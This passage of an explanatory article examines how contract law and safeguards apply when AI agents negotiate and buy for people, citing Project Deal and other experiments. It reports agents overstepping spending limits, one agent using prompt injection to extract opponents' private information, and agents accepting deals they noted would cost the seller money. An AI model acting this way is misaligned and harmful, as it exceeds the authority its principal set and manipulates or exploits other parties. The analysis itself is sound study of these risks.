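Clubic points to the mandate, which the French Civil Code has governed since 1804. Under a mandate, a person authorizes someone else to act in their name, and the representative may not exceed that authority. An AI agent isn't a person, so it is unclear whether a buyer could invoke this rule when an agent breaks a spending limit. The weakest agents did so in up to 12 percent of consumer purchases.

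The most promising way out of a bad deal is the law of mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can usually undo a contract if it was wrong about a basic fact, the error had a large effect, the party had not taken on the risk of that error, and the other side had reason to know of it. A landlord whose agent drops a zero from the rent may therefore escape the lease. Bad judgment doesn't count as a mistake, so the owner of the folding bike could not recover the $27 that Haiku failed to get for it.

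The law of mistake depends partly on what the other side knew, and that test is hard to apply to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and most of the judges ruled that it had no right to. Because the program that profited followed fixed rules, they looked at what its programmer knew and found that he knew of no mistake.

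A language model's private notes make the question harder. If a buyer's agent writes that the seller will lose money at 35 and then accepts, the note is evidence that the error was obvious. It is unsettled whether a court would treat the agent's note as the buyer's own knowledge. A deal would probably be easier to undo if the stronger agent caused the mistake. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that made opponents reveal private information.

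Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's program can cancel the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error and they act promptly. This rewards companies that add a confirmation step, because fewer of their contracts can be cancelled. But the rule covers errors by the individual, so it may protect a shopper who types an order and not one who sends an agent.

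Newer rules deal with automated systems more directly. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission on trade law, includes an optional rule on unexpected actions. A party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if that side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew or should have known this. The rule would cover an agent that sells far below cost for no visible reason, and would give a stronger agent a reason to query such an offer.

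### Checks, disclosure and standards

The simplest protection is to check a deal before accepting it. But the profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would not have helped most Haiku users in Project Deal, because their agents usually got a worse price without taking a loss. Comparing the price with those of similar items would be more useful for them, though an unusual item may have no good match.

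A person could also approve each deal. Anthropic does not recommend the unsupervised setup of Project Deal for real use, and NDTV Profit relays a Financial Times report that the company is consulting law firms on how negotiators treat each other and considering how often agents should check with their users. Approval would probably have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, but it can also block good deals. In the chip game, the advisor and the delegate ran on the same agent, and players sent the advisor's offers unchanged only 70.6 percent of the time. Zhu, Thain and colleagues think the players' edits removed complicated but valuable trades. The players still preferred the advisor, by 107 to 47. Approval seems most useful for large or irreversible deals, where an error would do more harm than a missed trade.

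Disclosing which model an agent runs on would help people who can't judge its quality from results. Until recently nobody could check such a disclosure, and a service could quietly substitute a cheaper model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic is developing to give cryptographic proof of which model produced a response. A principal could use this proof to confirm they got the agent they paid for.

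Disclosing the model to the other side is riskier. A firm that learns it faces a weak agent could choose its own model or its opening price accordingly. Businesses may also treat shoppers differently once they know an agent is involved. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells AI negotiation tools to car buyers. He accepts that a dealer may verify that an agent is authorized, but objects to dealers refusing an agent because it makes the buyer better at bargaining, a position in which he has a commercial interest. An agent can prove it is authorized without revealing which model it runs on. Sierra and Meta have announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which is meant to let businesses recognize authorized agents.

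Minimum standards are another option. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Project Swap compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. It suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. An exam could screen out models that accept losses or break budgets, but it would do little about the gap in Project Deal, because Haiku 4.5 would pass most such exams and still lose to Opus 4.5. The test of understanding looks more valuable, since agents that misread their owners' tastes on 39 percent of pairs can bargain skillfully for a book their owner doesn't prefer.

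Principals could also decide in advance when their agents should correct the other side. Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to the Financial Times. Such a document could require the agent to fix missing or misrecorded terms and never confirm a false belief. It could also let the principal choose what the agent does when the other side is about to accept a loss. General instructions about tone had little effect on prices in Project Deal, so the rules would have to name specific actions. Some evidence suggests that agents follow such instructions. In Project Swap, agents told to make sure everyone got a book settled for a lower-ranked one twice as often as ruthless agents did. Being considerate lowered their scores by only 0.02, a sixth of the loss from using the weaker model.
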